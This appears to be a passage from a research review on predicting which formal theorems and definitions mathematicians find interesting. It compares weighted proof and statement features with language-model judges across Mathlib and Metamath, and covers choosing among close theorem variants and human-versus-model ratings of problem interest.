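The study describes each theorem by features available once it is proved. Some concern the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, how improbable it is under a language model, and how far its embedding is from those of earlier results. Others concern the proof, including its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and the mix of subfields it draws on. A separate group measures how much the result is used in later theorems.

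The program converts each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield and adds them up with weights:

$$I(x)=\sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(x).$$

$\varphi_k(x)$ is the percentile of theorem $x$ on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight. For each label, the program finds the weights that best separate labelled theorems from the others, then tests them on files it didn't use for fitting. The ranking score is the probability that a random labelled theorem gets a higher $I$ than a random unlabelled one from the same subfield. Random ranking would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1.

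### How well features and judges predict the labels

The comparison includes a language model that rated, from 0 to 9, how significant mathematicians would find each result. Its input omitted the theorem's name, and it wasn't trained on the labels.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
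| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the full set. The ratio of proof length to statement length is a popular measure of interest, but it has obvious exceptions. Some dull calculations have short statements and long proofs, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

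The features' lead over the judge is partly unfair because they include information about the proof. When the judge was also given the proof, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features for marked and named theorems and led by 0.045 for listed ones. Gangloff attributes this to the judge's knowledge of the canon (the results that people teach and survey), which no description of the theorem itself contains. The judges were Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, open models from 2024 that are far behind current ones, so these scores don't set a limit on what a language model can do.

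A judge might also succeed because it has memorized which theorems a paper highlighted. To test this, Gangloff had the judge rank the results within papers posted after the model's release. A result counted as highlighted if the paper's introduction stated it. The judge scored 0.702 on these papers and 0.674 on older ones, so it wasn't relying on memory.

Adding a theorem's later use to the other features changed the ranking scores by at most 0.003. This suggests that an agent wouldn't need to wait for theorems to be reused before predicting which ones people will select.

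Measures with these scores are accurate enough to help with a search but not to guide one on their own. A score of 0.783 means that, on average, about 22% of the unmarked theorems in a subfield outrank a given marked one. In a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, more than 2,000 would rank higher. An agent that generates millions of results would still have far too many to keep.

### One set of weights for different groups

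The three labels come from different groups of people, who might value different things. To find out, Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to all three labels and compared it with weights adjusted to each. The measure is the share of the above-chance score that the shared weights keep:

$$s=\frac{\text{score with shared weights}-0.5}{\text{score with own weights}-0.5}.$$

For marked theorems, the shared weights score 0.758 and the adjusted weights score 0.783. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives $s=0.258/0.283$, or 91%. The value of $s$ is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. These percentages are shares of what the features can predict, so they exclude any aspect of interest that the features miss.

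The shared weights favour theorems that differ from earlier results and have proofs that are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of results and draw on several subfields. The weights also work to some extent in libraries built by other people. On a list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, another system for formal proofs, a version with five features scored 0.769, while weights fitted to that library scored 0.778.

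The weights did badly on a different group of Metamath theorems, those whose names don't come from a person. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. The score was 0.416, worse than chance, because the weights favor depth and these laws have very little. An agent that used the weights as its only filter could discard some of the most basic results in mathematics.

Separate weights for each subfield, such as algebra or probability, predicted no better than pooled ones and often did worse. Each subfield has less data, which makes its weights noisier, so this result doesn't prove that algebraists and probabilists have the same taste. Individual authors did show small but stable preferences of their own.

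### Choosing among close variants

Ranking theorems across a library is a different problem from trivial variation. An agent exploring mathematics will often have several versions of one theorem and must decide which to keep. Gangloff tested this with variants written by a language model. For the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, the four kinds might look like this:

| Kind of variant | Example |
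|---|---|
| Specialisation | The sum of 4 and any even number is even |
| Weakening | The sum of two even numbers is never 7 |
| Reformulation | If $a$ and $b$ are even, then $b+a$ is even |
| Generalisation | The sum of any number of even numbers is even |

The study uses the term "trivial variant" only for reformulations, but specialisations and weakenings can add just as little. The language model wrote 21,486 variants. Lean accepted 13,420 of them as well formed and not definitionally equal to the original, and an automatic prover proved 6,238. The result was 1,467 groups, each containing an original theorem and its proved variants, typically six candidates in total. Since every candidate was true, a ranking method couldn't succeed just by spotting false statements.

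The program learned new weights for this task from 5,502 pairs of a real theorem and a variant, built from other theorems. The table shows how often each method put the real theorem first:

| Method | All variants | Reformulations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 26% |
| Weights learned from marked theorems | 28% | 37% |
| Language-model judge | 34% | 45% |
| Weights learned from variants, all features | 55% | 62% |
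| The same, without the preceding text | 33% | not reported |

The weights that had ranked the whole library quite well were only a little better than chance at telling a real theorem from its variants within a group. They heavily favour longer statements. Across the library, this helps to separate main results from small lemmas, but weakenings and generalisations are often longer than the real theorem, so favouring length tends to rank them above it.

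The new weights seem much better, scoring 62% to the judge's 45%, but almost all of their success came from features that measure how improbable the statement is under a language model, given the text that precedes it in the file. The file's author wrote that text to lead up to the theorem, so it reveals which version the author was going to choose, and an agent that has just invented six versions has no such text.

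Gangloff confirmed the leak by comparing real theorems with ordinary lemmas from the same files. When the model scored both statements after reading the text preceding the real theorem, it assigned the theorem lower surprise in 70% of pairs. When it scored each statement after reading that statement's own preceding text, it did so in only 54% of pairs.

Without these features, the weights ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance and 34% for the judge. Even this small gain may not reflect what makes a theorem good. The next test trained the weights without one kind of variant, then used them to choose between real theorems and variants of that kind. It also left out counts of a statement's arguments, which can reveal how the language model built a variant. With chance at 50%, the weights picked the real theorem in 55% of pairs for weakenings and 56% for generalisations.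 For specialisations they picked it in only 16%, because they had learned patterns typical of the model that wrote the variants.

Choosing between versions of a prominent theorem is the most direct test of the problem in these studies, and the features failed it. Without the leak, they still distinguished a singled-out theorem from an ordinary lemma in about 60% of pairs, compared with 65% for the judge.

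Two things make the result less bleak. First, a true generalisation may be more valuable than the version people kept, but the test counts it as a mistake. Second, the judge rated each statement separately, while OMNI's judge compares new tasks with what the agent can already do. Gangloff suggests comparing the variants with one another, for example by what each would help to prove.

HR's logical test would help with part of this, because specialisations and weakenings follow from the original theorem. But a rule that always kept the stronger statement would also replace the theorem people chose with any generalisation of it.

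### Definitions and their later use

Definitions are harder to judge than theorems. Mathlib's documentation marks 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as important. Ranking definitions by the features available when they were written scored 0.609, ranking them by later use scored 0.677, and the judge scored 0.549. Weights learned on theorems scored 0.522 when applied to definitions, barely above chance.

Gangloff also used Mathlib's history to test whether the form of a definition predicts how much people will use it. The task was to predict which of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would be among the most used tenth in a 2026 version. Once the model included how much each definition was already used, the other features did not improve the predictions.

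Unlike theorems, which are valuable largely for their content, definitions are valuable for what people can do with them. This matters for open-ended systems because a new concept can make whole areas accessible. Much of number theory, for instance, was inaccessible to FERMAT until it had defined prime numbers. An agent could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use, but waiting to see which are useful would have the same drawbacks as it does with a library of skills.

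### Asking people and models directly

Labels don't record why people chose a result, so other researchers have asked for ratings. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people with some college mathematics rate competition problems for interest and difficulty, and gave the same task to 12 language models. The models' average ratings explained 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings, so the best models matched people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would.

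But the models' ratings of interest tended to follow difficulty too closely. Ratings of difficulty explained at least 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' ratings of interest, compared with 47% for a typical person. Such models could be poor filters for Minimo, whose contrived theorem about $e$ was hard for the agent to prove but otherwise of little interest.

Most models also gave a narrower range of answers than people when Mishra and colleagues compared them with 48 participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The participants disagreed widely about how much qualities such as elegance matter, but most models gave only one or two different answers per quality over 50 attempts. Combining several models brought the spread of interest ratings much closer to people's, so a panel of models might judge better than a single one.

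Gangloff describes a 2026 survey by Quaresma and Graziani in which experts connected interest in geometric theorems with simplicity, surprise, depth, usefulness, beauty, and historical or teaching value, but not with difficulty. Gangloff also describes a 2024 study by Gu and Krenn in which GPT-4o predicted which research ideas experts would find interesting. Its ranking score was about 0.67, slightly above the 0.64 of a model trained on the experts' ratings, but the trained model was more accurate about the ideas at the top of its ranking.

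Agreement was weakest on problems written by language models. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones, and asked a new group of people to rate the rest. People found many of them interesting, with average ratings of about 60 out of 100. But even the closest-matching model's ratings explained only about 11% of the variation in people's ratings, which was not statistically significant. Part of the drop in agreement may be due to the choice of problems, since the first set included "What is 28 + 13?", which is easy to recognise as dull. But the judge in a self-play system has to rate model-written problems, and a model that matches human taste on textbook problems may not match it on these.
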